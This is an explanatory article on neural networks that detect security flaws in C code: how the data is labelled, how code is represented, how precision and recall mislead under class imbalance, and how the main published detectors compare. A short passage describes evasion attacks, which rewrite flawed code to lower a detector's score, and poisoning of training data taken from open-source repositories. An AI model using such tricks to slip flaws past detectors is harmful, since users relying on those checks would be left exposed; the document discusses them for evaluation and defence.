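# Weaknesses of neural networks that look for security flaws in software

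## How a neural network is used to find security flaws

Neural vulnerability detection uses a trained neural network, called a detector, to predict whether program code contains a security flaw. Researchers began to build many detectors around 2018, once public repositories held enough code to train on, and they have since moved from small purpose-built networks to large language models. *Deep Learning Aided Software Vulnerability Detection* (Uddin, Zhang and Hei, 2025) reviews 34 of the more influential studies from 2017 to 2024. Researchers hope that a network can learn from examples what flawed code looks like, without an expert describing every kind of mistake in advance. It is hard to tell whether networks do learn this, partly because the usual ways of scoring a detector can make a nearly useless one look good.

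### Flaws and the catalogues that list them

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that an attacker can exploit. *Vulnerabilities* (2022), a page by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines it as a weakness in the code's logic that, when exploited, damages confidentiality, integrity or availability. In other words, the attacker reads data that should be secret, alters data or the program's behaviour, or stops the program from working. A mistake that nobody can exploit is a bug but not a vulnerability. This distinction matters for detectors because whether a mistake can be exploited often depends on code elsewhere in the program.

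The invented C function below takes a name that a user has typed, copies it into a local array and passes it on.

```c
void save_name(const char *input) {
    char name[16];
    strcpy(name, input);
    store(name);
}
```

C stores a piece of text as a row of characters with a zero byte at the end. The library function `strcpy` copies characters until it reaches that zero byte, and it does not check how much room the destination has. The array `name` has room for 15 characters and the zero byte. If the user types 40 characters, `strcpy` writes the surplus into whatever memory lies next to the array. This is a buffer overflow, and MITRE's *CWE-120*, the catalogue entry for exactly this mistake, lists crashes and the execution of an attacker's own code among the consequences. The repaired version has one more line:

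```c
void save_name(const char *input) {
    char name[16];
    if (strlen(input) >= sizeof(name)) return;
    strcpy(name, input);
    store(name);
}
```

The function now stops before copying if the text is too long, so the remaining call to `strcpy` is harmless. Removing a single character from the check would break this repair. With `>` in place of `>=`, a name of exactly 16 characters would pass, and its zero byte would land one position past the end of the array. MITRE warns of such off-by-one errors even where programmers switch to copying functions that take a length limit.

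Two catalogues with similar names record these flaws. CWE, the Common Weakness Enumeration, lists types of mistake, such as copying without a length check (CWE-120), whatever program they occur in. CVE, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, lists individual cases in particular versions of particular software. If `save_name` shipped in a product and someone reported the flaw, it would get its own CVE identifier, and CWE-120 would describe its type. MITRE's *CWE Glossary* similarly defines a weakness as a condition that could contribute to a vulnerability under certain circumstances, and a vulnerability as a flaw that someone can exploit.

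The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs, contains every CVE entry. NIST used to try to add details such as severity scores and lists of affected products to all of them. Submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and although its staff completed nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, NIST (2026) announced that from 15 April 2026 it would add these details only to entries that meet certain criteria. According to SecurityWeek (2026), these entries cover flaws that attackers are known to exploit, flaws in software that federal agencies use, and flaws in software that the government classes as critical.

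The number of reported flaws has since grown. Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026) put the NVD's count for January to late July 2026 at 45,207, with no rise in the number of flaws that attackers exploited. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that by mid-November the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs for the year and the tracking site CVE.ICU had counted 97,664, compared with CVE.ICU's count of 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the increase to people searching code with AI tools. This is decent evidence that current tools find many real flaws, but it doesn't show how many they miss or how many false alarms people discarded for each flaw recorded.

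### Rules and random inputs

Programmers used static analysis to find flaws long before neural networks. It examines code without running it, usually by checking it against rules that experts wrote. A crude rule for the example would be "warn about every `strcpy` into an array of fixed size". This rule catches the flawed `save_name` but also raises a false alarm on the repaired version. A more precise rule looks for a length check before the copy, but it must recognise every way a programmer might write that check, including placing it in another function.

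Dynamic analysis runs the program and watches its behaviour. Its best-known form is fuzzing, in which a tool feeds the program large numbers of random or odd inputs and watches for failures. A fuzzer that entered names of many lengths would soon overflow the array, and it could give the developer the input that caused the overflow, which no static rule can do. But if `save_name` runs only after a successful login, random input may never reach it. Uddin and colleagues add that fuzzing takes a lot of time and computing power, needs expertise, and can still miss some types of flaw or report false ones.

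In *Automated software vulnerability detection with machine learning* (2018), Harer, Kim and colleagues complained that existing tools caught only the limited set of errors their rules described. They instead built a system that learned the patterns from hundreds of thousands of open-source C and C++ functions. The system is old and small by present standards, but all its working parts are easy to see.

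### From a function to a score

The first decision is how much code to give the network at a time. Uddin and colleagues distinguish four sizes: a whole file or program, a function, a slice (statements related by meaning, though not necessarily next to each other), and a token (one word or symbol of code). If the network flags a file of several thousand lines, an expert still has to find the mistake in it. Smaller units lose the links between statements that make the code dangerous. Most researchers have settled on the function. The standard task in the field is function-level classification, which means labelling a single function, shown alone, as vulnerable or not vulnerable. *Llama-based source code vulnerability detection* (2025) still describes a yes-or-no answer as the typical framing now that language models are used for the task.

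A neural network computes with numbers, so code must be converted into them. Harer and colleagues wrote a program that splits each function into tokens and removes the comments. It replaces variable names with placeholders numbered in order of appearance, so that the network cannot use the programmer's choice of names. Keywords and system calls keep their names. In the running example, `input` and `name` would become two placeholders, `strcpy` would stay unchanged, and the number 16 would become a 1 followed by a 6, because the program splits whole numbers into digits.

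The simplest way to turn tokens into numbers is to count how often each one occurs, but this discards their order. A function that checks the length before copying could have the same counts as one that checks it too late, after copying. Harer and colleagues also used word2vec, a method that gives each token a list of numbers (a vector) chosen so that tokens from similar surroundings get similar vectors. Word2vec needs no labels, and they ran it on 6.3 million functions. Each function then becomes a sequence of vectors in the same order as its tokens.

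That sequence goes into the network, in this case a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters to each short stretch of tokens in turn and combines the results into an estimated probability that the function is faulty. Other designs work on graphs of the program's structure, and many later detectors are code language models, which are transformer networks pre-trained on large amounts of program text. In *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, for example, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) adapted five of these models, with 60 million to 7 billion adjustable parameters, to the same yes-or-no task.

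A network learns to recognise flaws through training, which shows it many labelled functions and adjusts its parameters until its scores fit the labels. What it learns therefore depends on where the labels come from. Harer and colleagues took theirs from the Clang static analyser, a rule-based tool, and counted any function with a relevant warning as "buggy". This gave them plenty of data, but it meant their network was learning to imitate Clang. If it found a real flaw that Clang had missed, the evaluation would have counted that as a mistake. They knew this and hoped to add other sources later. Most builders of later datasets instead use fixing commits, the recorded code changes that repaired known flaws. They label the version of a function before the change as vulnerable and the version after it as harmless.

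The last step is to compare the network's score with a threshold and flag the code if the score is higher. Suppose a network gives the flawed `save_name` a score of 0.62 and the repaired one 0.58, which is plausible for two texts that differ in one line. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags both. At 0.6 it correctly flags only the flawed one, and at 0.7 it flags neither. A published result therefore applies to a network with a particular threshold, and whoever installs the detector may want a different one.

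With a large language model, a user can skip many of these steps by pasting in the function and asking whether it contains a security flaw. Agents are language models that search files, run tools and test their own findings over many steps, and they are not limited to a single function. Results for a trained classifier do not carry over to an agent, or vice versa.

### Counting the mistakes

Comparing a detector's answers with the correct labels gives four counts. True positives ($TP$) are vulnerable functions that the detector flagged, and false negatives ($FN$) are vulnerable functions that it missed. False positives ($FP$) are harmless functions that it flagged, and true negatives ($TN$) are harmless functions that it cleared. The common measures are ratios of these:

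$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

$$\text{false-positive rate} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN} \qquad \text{false-negative rate} = \frac{FN}{TP+FN} = 1 - \text{recall}$$

$$F1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

Precision is the share of alarms that are right, and recall is the share of flaws that the detector finds. F1 is their harmonic mean, which is low if either is low. Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is nearly useless here, although most people would choose it first.

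The test set of PrimeVul, the collection that Ding and colleagues built, contains 695 vulnerable and 25,216 harmless functions. *Mitigating fix reversal* (2026) still uses the same split. A detector that always answers "harmless" would be right in 25,216 of 25,911 cases, an accuracy of 97.3%, without finding any flaws. The newer benchmark in *VulValidate* (2026) has 537,591 functions, of which 2.96% are vulnerable, so the same detector would score 97.04% there.

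A detector with 90% recall and a false-positive rate of only 7% would find about 625 of the 695 flaws. It would also flag about 1,765 of the 25,216 harmless functions, so only about 26% of its roughly 2,390 alarms would be right. The low false-positive rate can mislead because it is a share of the many harmless functions, whereas a developer experiences false alarms as a share of all alarms.

| | Alarms | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
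|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "harmless", full test set | 0 | 97.3% | undefined | 0% | 0% |
| 90% recall, 7% false positives, full test set | about 2,390 | 92.9% | 26% | 90% | 41% |
| Same detector, 695 vulnerable and 695 harmless | about 674 | 91.5% | 93% | 90% | 91% |

The detector that finds 625 flaws has lower accuracy than the one that finds none. The bottom row is more worrying, because the detector is the same but its precision rises from 26% to 93% when the test has as many vulnerable functions as harmless ones. Researchers do balance their data this way. *Llama-based source code vulnerability detection* started from 188,636 functions, 5.7% of them vulnerable, and deleted harmless ones at random until the classes were equal. Balancing has a sound purpose, since a model trained on lopsided data may just learn to label every function harmless, and the paper states that the result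 does not reflect real code. Still, precision or F1 from a balanced test does not predict what a developer will see.

If $\pi$ is the share of functions that are vulnerable, the general relation is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{recall}}{\pi \cdot \text{recall} + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{false-positive rate}}$$

In the PrimeVul test set, the share of functions that are vulnerable, $\pi$, is 2.7%. It may well be lower in real projects, because PrimeVul takes its harmless functions from the commits that fixed the flaws, and most code in a project isn't changed in such commits. If one function in a thousand were vulnerable, a detector with 90% recall and a 7% false-positive rate would be correct in about 1.3% of its alarms. Its false-positive rate would have to fall to about 2.5%, with recall unchanged, for half of its alarms on the PrimeVul test set to be correct.

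A precision of 26% is still useful to a security team with time to check the results. An auditor who picked functions from that test set at random would read about 37 for each flaw found, but fewer than four when working from the detector's list. Three false alarms out of four is probably too many, though, for a tool that interrupts every programmer at every change.

Harer and colleagues ran into the same effect. They summarised their detectors over all possible thresholds in two ways. One plots recall against the false-positive rate, and the area under that curve was 0.87 for their best model, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfection 1. The other plots precision against recall, and there the same model reached 0.49. They considered the second figure more relevant, because fewer than 4% of their test functions were "buggy". (Guessing would score about 0.04 on it, so the network had certainly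 learned something.)

Ding and colleagues object to F1 as well. It does react to the shortage of flaws, as the drop from 91% to 41% in the table shows, but it gives the same weight to a missed flaw as to a false alarm, and in practice the two are not equally harmful. They propose setting a limit on the false-positive rate that developers will tolerate, 0.5% in their experiments, and reporting the false-negative rate under that limit. On the PrimeVul test set, the limit allows 126 false alarms. CodeBERT, a code language model, had a respectable F1 of 62.88% on an older dataset called BigVul, but it missed 81.77% of the flaws there under the 0.5% limit. The choice of limit is a judgement, and a team that could tolerate 2% would get a lower false-negative rate.

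### Two kinds of vulnerable, and where the network can fail

The word "vulnerable" has two uses in this field, and papers slide between them. `save_name` is vulnerable because an attacker can overflow its array. A detector is vulnerable, in a different sense, if it gives wrong answers that someone can foresee or provoke. The flaw is in the analysed program and would be there if nobody had ever trained a network. The detector's weakness puts no flaw into any program; it lets an existing one go unnoticed, or buries it under false alarms. (CWE's "weakness" is about program code and has nothing to do with the network.)

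A detector can go wrong at several points, starting with the data. Suppose the commit that fixed `save_name` also made `store` report more errors. The usual labelling rule marks the old version of every function the commit changed as vulnerable, so the harmless `store` enters the training set as an example of a flaw. Ding and colleagues often found changes like this when they checked labels by hand.

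The task may have no right answer, because whether the unrepaired `save_name` is exploitable depends on its calling context, the code outside the function that determines which inputs can reach it. If every caller cuts names to 15 characters, no attacker can overflow the array. If one caller passes text straight from the network, an attacker can overflow it by sending a long enough name. The function is the same in both programs, so a detector that receives only the function must give the same answer for both.

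A network may also learn shortcuts, which is what researchers call features that correlate with the label in a dataset but have nothing to do with the flaw. If functions with `strcpy` are more often vulnerable in the training set, a network can score well by reacting to that word, but it will then flag the repaired `save_name` along with the flawed one.

All of this can happen without any ill will, but an attacker has two further ways to make the network give a wrong answer. In an evasion attack, the attacker rewrites flawed code, without changing its behaviour, until its score drops below the threshold. In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training examples, which can teach the network the wrong answer before anyone installs it. Detectors learn largely from open-source repositories, and strangers can contribute code to many of those.

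## The main detector designs and the scores their authors reported

Detector designs differ mainly in how they represent code for the network. A design can turn `save_name` into a few selected lines, a sequence of tokens or a graph, and each form keeps some of the differences between the flawed and repaired versions and loses others. Nearly all the published scores come from the designers' own tests, and scores from before 2025 are best read as what was claimed at the time.

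### Slices and recurrent networks

Li, Zou and colleagues (2018), in *VulDeePecker*, wanted a detector that could point to the flawed lines, which a verdict on a long function doesn't do. Their system starts from calls to library functions, because many flaws involve a misused call. For each call it collects the lines connected with the call's arguments, wherever in the program they are. This is program slicing. A backward slice holds the lines that can affect an argument, and a forward slice holds the lines that the argument can affect. Since `strcpy` takes no input directly from outside the program, VulDeePecker slices backward from it. For the flawed `save_name` that gives:

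```c
void save_name(const char *input)
char name[16];
strcpy(name, input);
```

The call to `store` comes too late to affect the copy, so the slice excludes it. If another function calls `save_name`, the slice also includes the lines in that function that produced `input`, which gives the network some of the calling context.

The system then replaces the programmer's names in the slice with numbered placeholders and represents each token as a word2vec vector, much as Harer and colleagues did. The network accepts exactly 50 tokens. The three lines above use 21. If a backward slice is too long, the system cuts it from the beginning, where the callers' lines are.

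A recurrent network processes these vectors in order. It keeps a state $h_t$, a list of numbers that summarises the tokens so far, and updates it with each new token $x_t$:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

The training signal from early tokens fades over many updates in a plain recurrent network. Li and colleagues therefore used long short-term memory (LSTM), a variant with memory cells that can hold a value over many tokens. They ran one LSTM forward and another backward over each slice, because lines before or after a call can be relevant to its arguments. Final layers use the combined states to classify the slice as vulnerable or not.

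Their dataset had 61,638 slices, 17,725 of them vulnerable, and covered buffer errors and resource management errors. Some slices came from 19 C and C++ products with entries in the NVD. Far more came from the Software Assurance Reference Dataset (SARD), a NIST collection with many small programs written as test cases. On buffer errors, VulDeePecker reached an F1 of 90.5%, compared with 47.3% for Checkmarx, a commercial analyser with hand-written rules. On the slices from real products alone, however, its F1 was 80.8%, and its false-positive rate was 22.9%, compared with 3.4% on the SARD slices. Li and colleagues suspect that the network had too few real examples to learn from, as SARD supplied about 18 times as many. Another likely reason is that test programs resemble one another more than real ones do.

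A more basic problem is that VulDeePecker follows only data dependency, which links a line to the lines that computed the values it uses. In the running example, the length check in the repaired `save_name` computes nothing that `strcpy` uses, but it determines whether `strcpy` runs, which is a control dependency. A slice built strictly from data dependency leaves the check out, so the flawed and repaired functions give the same slice for `strcpy`, and no network could tell them apart. (The repaired version has an extra slice for its call to `strlen`, but the network classifies each slice separately.) When identical slices turned up with opposite labels, Li and colleagues deleted them. This repair wouldn't have entered their real-product data anyway, because for that data they used only fixes that deleted or changed a line, and this one only adds a line.

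*SySeVR* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2018) added control dependency to the backward slices so that they keep the check. It also started slices from arrays, pointers and arithmetic, and covered 126 types of flaw, though again mostly in SARD programs. Across six kinds of network, control dependency cut the false-negative rate by 19.6 percentage points on average. It raised the F1 of the best network, a bidirectional one with gated recurrent units (GRUs), which are similar to the LSTM, from 72.3% to 85.9%. Trained on all 341,536 training slices, that network reached 92.6%.

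VulDeePecker scored 66.6% in that last comparison, down from 90.5%. Its designers attributed the drop to the missing control dependency and to the many flaws in the new data that did not involve library calls. That explanation is fair, but the detector's score still fell 24 points on a new test set within a year, in an evaluation by its own designers.

Li and colleagues also traced some of SySeVR's mistakes to single tokens. Many missed flaws were associated with the word `if`, which occurs mostly in harmless slices, and many false alarms with library calls and their arguments, which occur mostly in vulnerable ones. The network had apparently learned, in part, to treat an `if` as a sign of safe code and a library call as a sign of vulnerable code. Adding `if (input == NULL) return;` to the start of the flawed `save_name` would not limit the length of the name, but it could well lower the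 score.

### Whole functions and convolutional networks

In *Automated Vulnerability Detection in Source Code Using Deep Representation Learning* (2018), Russell, Kim and colleagues classified whole functions rather than slices, using a larger version of Harer and colleagues' convolutional design. They gathered more than 12 million functions from the Debian Linux distribution, GitHub and Juliet, a NIST suite of synthetic test programs. Code that appears in both the training and test sets inflates scores, so they removed every function that matched another after simplification. This and other cuts left about 1.27 million real functions and 11,896 of Juliet's 121,353.

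Labels for the real functions came from three rule-based analysers: Clang, Cppcheck and Flawfinder. Security researchers reviewed the 390 types of warning these tools give and picked 149 that probably indicate a vulnerability. As with Harer's labels, a test on these labels can't show that the network beats the tools.

The text preparation is severe. It reduces all C and C++ code to 156 different tokens, and every identifier becomes a placeholder. The network therefore has no way to tell `name` from `input`, or to notice a check that measures the wrong variable. Each token gets a vector of 13 numbers, and 512 filters pass over the sequence. A filter covers nine tokens at a time, and only its strongest response in the whole function counts. Leaving out a rescaling step, filter $k$ contributes

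$$z_k = \max_i \; \max\big(0,\; w_k \cdot x_{i:i+8} + b_k\big)$$

where $x_{i:i+8}$ stands for the vectors of nine neighbouring tokens and training sets the weights $w_k$ and $b_k$. In the repaired `save_name`, the comparison `strlen(input) >= sizeof(name)` happens to be exactly nine tokens long, so a single filter can respond to it. No filter can cover both `strlen` and `strcpy`, though, because a window would need 13 tokens to reach from one to the other. The outer maximum also discards positions. The network can register that a function contains a length check and a copy, but it gets little information about which comes first.

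The best results on real code came from feeding the 512 numbers to a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. It reached an F1 of 56.6% on a test set in which 6.5% of the functions were vulnerable. A random forest given only token counts, which ignore the order of the code, reached 49.8%, most of the network's score. Russell and colleagues found that this simpler model relied on signs of length and complexity, and on combinations of calls that programmers often misuse, such as `memcpy`.

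The convolutional network scored 84.0% on Juliet, where the correct labels are known, and Clang scored 45.0%. Russell and colleagues attribute the network's higher score on Juliet to the suite's consistent style and its many examples of each flaw. But the comparison favors the network, because it had trained on Juliet programs and Clang had not.

The design is still in use. In a paper also titled *Automated Vulnerability Detection in Source Code Using Deep Representation Learning*, Seas, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) train a convolutional network for C code on the same machine-labelled data and on Juliet. They report a low false-positive rate on Linux kernel code.

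### Graphs of a program's structure

In a row of tokens, lines that depend on each other may be far apart. Zhou, Siow and colleagues (2019), in *Devign*, instead turned each function into a graph. Its nodes come from the syntax tree, which breaks a function down into statements, the statements into expressions, and those into single tokens. Four kinds of relation connect them:

- Syntax edges link each part to the larger part that contains it.
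- Control-flow edges link statements in the order in which they can run. In the repaired `save_name`, two such edges leave the length check, one to `return` and one to `strcpy`.
- Data-flow edges follow variables. One kind links each use of a variable to the last place that read it, and so joins the `input` in `strcpy` to the `input` in `strlen`. In the flawed version there is no earlier read to link to.
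- Sequence edges link neighbouring tokens, as in ordinary text.

Each node starts with a vector that encodes its code (through word2vec) and its type. The network then updates all nodes at once, in steps. In every step, node $j$ first adds up messages from the nodes $i$ that have an edge of type $p$ to it, and then combines the result with its own previous state:

$$a_{j,p}^{(t-1)} = \sum_{i \,\to_p\, j} \big(W_p\, h_i^{(t-1)} + b\big) \qquad\qquad h_j^{(t)} = \mathrm{GRU}\Big(h_j^{(t-1)},\; \sum_p a_{j,p}^{(t-1)}\Big)$$

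Here $h_j^{(t)}$ is the state of node $j$ after $t$ steps. The weights $W_p$ differ by edge type, so a message along a control-flow edge can have a different effect from one along a data-flow edge. The GRU, a gated unit from recurrent networks, controls how much of the old state is kept. Devign takes six steps, so information can travel across six edges. A final convolutional part combines the node states into the probability that the function is vulnerable.

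For training data, four security researchers spent 600 hours sorting commits from the Linux kernel, QEMU, Wireshark and FFmpeg into those that fixed a vulnerability and those that didn't. Zhou and colleagues took the vulnerable functions from the fixing commits in the usual way, and the harmless functions from the other commits, as they were before the change. This dataset would therefore have excluded the repaired `save_name`, and Devign's training didn't require it to tell a flaw from its fix.

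On the four projects combined Devign reached an F1 of 73.3%, and the best rival, an LSTM with an attention mechanism, got 68.7%. But 47% of these functions were vulnerable, and in such data a high F1 comes cheaply. A detector that flags everything has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share of vulnerable functions $\pi$, which gives

$$F1 = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}$$

or about 64% here. For the Linux kernel, where Devign had its best F1 of 85.0%, Zhou and colleagues credit the kernel's good coding style. The share of vulnerable functions explains it better. In the Linux data it was 68%, and flagging everything would have scored 81%.

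Devign also reports a test in which only 10% of the functions were vulnerable. The model's F1 dropped to 27.3%, still well above Flawfinder's 10.4% and Cppcheck's 2.3%. The paper reports 74% accuracy on functions from 40 recent CVEs, but all of these functions were vulnerable, so the figure is a recall and doesn't measure false alarms.

The graph itself helped less than one might expect. With control-flow edges alone, Devign scored 71.3%, two points below the full version.

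### What DeepDFA takes from classical analysis

Steenhoek, Gao and Le (2022), in *Dataflow Analysis-Inspired Deep Learning for Efficient Vulnerability Detection*, objected that word vectors of statements don't capture how values move, even if a network passes them along data-flow edges. They built their detector, DeepDFA, around an old method from compilers. Reaching-definitions analysis works out, for each point in a program, which assignments could still be in force there. For a statement $v$ it repeats two rules until nothing changes:

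$$IN[v] = \bigcup_{u \,\in\, pred(v)} OUT[u] \qquad\qquad OUT[v] = GEN_v \cup (IN[v] - KILL_v)$$

The assignments in force before $v$ are those in force after any statement that can run just before it. $v$ then adds its own assignments ($GEN$) and removes those it overwrites ($KILL$). In Steenhoek and colleagues' example, a pointer starts as `NULL` and receives memory from `malloc` on only one branch. Where the branches meet again, both assignments are in force. If the next statement uses the pointer, the analysis has found a possible crash and its cause, the `NULL` assignment.

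These two rules closely resemble a step in a graph network, where a node gathers messages from its neighbours and then updates its state. DeepDFA uses this similarity by running a graph network on the control-flow graph. It initially represents each assignment by four properties: the function it calls, the data type, any constant and any operator. For `str = malloc(10 * argc)` these are `malloc`, `char*`, `10` and `*`. It leaves out variable names so that assignments from different programs can be compared. The network learns from labelled examples both its own versions of the two rules and which patterns are dangerous. Classical analysis needs hand-written conditions to identify dangerous patterns.

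This helps less with `save_name`, because the length check assigns nothing and the same assignments reach `strcpy` with or without it. The check gives DeepDFA an extra node and an extra path to the function's exit, but the dataflow facts DeepDFA was designed around are the same in both versions. Steenhoek and colleagues accept that reaching definitions can't handle every kind of flaw, and suggest adding other analyses.

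DeepDFA was tested on BigVul, which has 188,636 functions, about 6% of them vulnerable. Its F1 was 68.3%, with a recall of 92.8% and a precision of 54.0%. Devign, retrained on the same data, scored 26.9%. DeepDFA trained in nine minutes, compared with over ten hours for the transformer detectors that beat it, and did as well with some 50 vulnerable examples as with the whole training set. This last result is a little suspicious, because 50 examples can hardly cover the variety of real flaws, and the network may be using something simpler that BigVul's vulnerable functions have in common.

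### Pre-trained code models and line scores

CodeBERT, introduced in *CodeBERT* (2020), is the best known of the code language models that researchers turn into detectors. It has 12 layers and 128 million parameters, according to *PTM4Tag+* (2024). Its pre-training needs no vulnerability labels. *Diet Code Is Healthy* (2022) describes two pre-training tasks. In one, the network predicts hidden tokens, such as `input` in `strcpy(name, input)`. In the other, it decides whether each token is original or a substitute. Both tasks teach the network what code usually looks like. This is useful background for a detector, but flawed code can also look usual, as an unchecked `strcpy` does.

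CodeBERT was pre-trained on functions paired with their descriptions, and *CommitBERT* (2021) lists the languages as Python, PHP, Go, Java, JavaScript and Ruby. The detectors built on CodeBERT mostly look for flaws in C and C++, but neither language is on that list.

To make a detector, researchers add a small layer that outputs a probability and continue the training on labelled functions, which adjusts the existing parameters as well. This is fine-tuning. Fu and Tantithamthavorn (2022), in *LineVul*, fine-tuned CodeBERT on BigVul and then used its attention weights to rank the lines of each flagged function. Attention is the step in which a transformer mixes information between tokens. For each pair of tokens it computes a weight

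$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_l \exp(q_i \cdot k_l/\sqrt{d})}$$

where $q_i$ and $k_j$ are vectors of length $d$ that the network derives from tokens $i$ and $j$. The new vector for token $i$ is an average over all tokens with these weights, so $\alpha_{ij}$ tells how much token $j$ contributed to it. In outline, LineVul adds up the weight that each token receives, sums this over the tokens of a line, and puts the lines with the highest totals at the top.

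Ideally, the `strcpy` line would rank first in the flawed `save_name`, but it might equally rank first in the repaired version, because a large weight shows where the network drew its information, not whether the line is wrong. Long lines also have an advantage because the score is a sum.

Fu and Tantithamthavorn claimed an F1 of 91% for LineVul at function level, 160% to 379% higher than the baselines. That implies an F1 of about 35% for the best baseline, a graph network called IVDetect, and 19% for VulDeePecker. At line level, they reported 12% to 25% higher top-10 accuracy, which is the share of vulnerable functions with a flawed line among the ten ranked highest. This measure is lenient for short functions. `save_name`, for example, has fewer than ten lines, so even a random ranking would succeed. They also measured how much code a reader must go through to find a fifth of the flawed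 lines, and LineVul required 29% to 53% less effort than the methods it was compared with.

Steenhoek and colleagues retrained LineVul and got 93.2%. UniXcoder, another code language model, reached 95.1%, and 96.5% when they combined it with DeepDFA. Plain CodeBERT scored 21.0% in the same table, which is odd because LineVul is a fine-tuned CodeBERT and the dataset is the same. Ding and colleagues, who also fine-tuned CodeBERT on BigVul, got 62.9%. These three models share an architecture, so most of the difference between their scores must come from how each team prepared the functions, divided them into training and test sets and ran the training.

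### Slices for large language models

CodeBERT accepts at most 512 tokens, and the older designs had similar limits (500 tokens for Russell's network and 500 graph nodes for Devign). Large language models accept far more, but irrelevant code can still obscure the few lines that matter. *LLMxCPG* (2025) combines such a model with slicing, which extracts only the lines relevant to a possible flaw. A static analysis builds a code property graph and uses it to find these lines. Like Devign's graph, it merges the syntax tree, control flow and data dependencies. A large language model fine-tuned on such slices then classifies them as vulnerable or not.

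In the running example, a search of the graph could start from the copy into a fixed-size array. It would pick up the array's declaration, the length check if there is one, and the lines elsewhere that supply `input`. If every caller cuts names to 15 characters, the slice can include the code that does so. The model then has the information it needs to call `save_name` harmless in that program, which a function-level classifier lacks. LLMxCPG also predicts that shorter, more relevant input will keep the model from learning superficial patterns, and reports that the detector still works after transformations of the code.

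The idea is close to VulDeePecker's, but with a much stronger model. It has the same weakness, because the model can only judge the code that the static analysis passes on. If the program reaches `save_name` through a function pointer that the analysis fails to follow, the slice leaves out the caller, and the model can't detect that the caller doesn't check the length. Researchers continue to work on combining static analysis with language models, for example in *Bridging Code Property Graphs and Language Models for Program Analysis* (2026), while agents avoid fixed slices by looking up code as needed.

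### What a held-out test can show

Nearly all the headline scores come from the same kind of trial. The designers split a dataset at random, train their detector on the larger part, and test it and a few competing detectors on the rest. The table lists each design's F1 score beside the F1 score for flagging every sample as vulnerable, which is calculated from the share of vulnerable samples in the dataset.

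| Detector | Test data | Share vulnerable | F1 if everything is flagged | Reported F1 | Best rival in the trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VulDeePecker | Buffer-error slices | 30% | 47% | 90.5% | Checkmarx, 47.3% |
| SySeVR | Slices, 126 flaw types | 13% | 24% | 92.6% | VulDeePecker, 66.6% |
| Russell's network with random forest | Debian and GitHub functions | 6.5% | 12% | 56.6% | Token counts, 49.8% |
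| Devign | Four C projects | 47% | 64% | 73.3% | LSTM with attention, 68.7% |
| Devign | The same projects, fewer flaws | 10% | 18% | 27.3% | Convolutional network, 17.9% |
| LineVul | BigVul | 6% | 11% | 91% | IVDetect, about 35% |
| DeepDFA | BigVul | 6% | 11% | 68.3% | UniXcoder, 95.1% |

Every detector in the table beats the trivial score, most of them by a wide margin, so they learned something that carries over to samples they had not trained on. Where several detectors were tested on the same dataset, as with BigVul, their scores also show which one fits that dataset best. Scores from different rows are not comparable. Checkmarx scored 47.3% on VulDeePecker's test, no better than a tool that flags every slice.

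The patterns that carried over to the test set might still be peculiar to the dataset. A random split puts functions from the same project, often by the same programmers, in both the training and test sets, and any mistake in the labelling method affects both sets of labels equally. A network can score higher by learning these peculiarities, which gives it an advantage over a rule-based tool that never trained on the dataset.

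Some teams also ran their detectors on software outside their datasets. VulDeePecker found four flaws in Xen, Seamonkey and Libav that the NVD did not list for those products. The other tools that Li and colleagues tried missed nearly all of them. SySeVR found 15, seven of which were still unrepaired. However, the NVD already listed the same or similar flaws for Qemu, Firefox or FFmpeg, which share code with the affected products and were among the 19 products that supplied training programs. Li and colleagues also don't say how many false alarms they had to sort through.

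Steenhoek and colleagues also tested their BigVul-trained detectors on DbgBench, a small set of bugs in C programs that BigVul does not contain, where several professional developers had agreed on the location of each bug. LineVul and UniXcoder, which had F1 scores above 93% on BigVul, found none of the 17 faulty functions. DeepDFA found 8.7 on average over three training runs, but it also flagged two of the five repaired functions. Steenhoek and colleagues conclude that DeepDFA can distinguish faulty code from repaired code, but the sample is too small to support that, and random guessing would do about as well. The other two detectors' failure to find any faulty functions is harder to attribute to chance, even with only 17 functions.

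## What surveys of the literature found

Literature surveys are fairly good evidence of whether the rest of the field tests its detectors the way the designers of the well-known ones do, but much weaker evidence of how good the detectors are. None of the surveys covers work after 2024, so their conclusions don't extend to the agents of 2025 and 2026.

### Reviews of the detectors

Lin, Wen and colleagues (2020), in *Software Vulnerability Detection Using Deep Neural Networks*, reviewed the field when it was about two years old. Deep learning had recently done well in speech recognition and machine translation, and researchers hoped that networks that could handle human language could also learn what makes code vulnerable. The review therefore focuses on how published designs learn the meaning of code, and describes the remaining challenges.

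Three years later, Shiri Harzevili, Boaye Belle and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Automated Software Vulnerability Detection*, compared 12 earlier reviews. They credit one by Lin and colleagues, presumably the same one, with covering data sources, ways of representing code, its conversion into vectors, and network designs, but not types of flaw. They credit none of the 12 with covering interpretability, meaning whether a person can find out why a model flagged a piece of code. The comparison needs some caution, since people who write a survey have a reason to show what the others lack, and five of the 12 get no credit for anything.

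Shiri Harzevili and colleagues analysed 67 papers published in 37 journals and conferences between 2011 and 2022. They recorded publication trends, datasets, network designs, the types of flaw covered and open problems. They list the discovery of previously unknown flaws as an advantage of neural networks over older methods. A held-out test can't establish this, because it scores a detector on flaws that someone has already found and labelled. They mention checks against real-world vulnerabilities, but say only that researchers "may" add them after the usual test.

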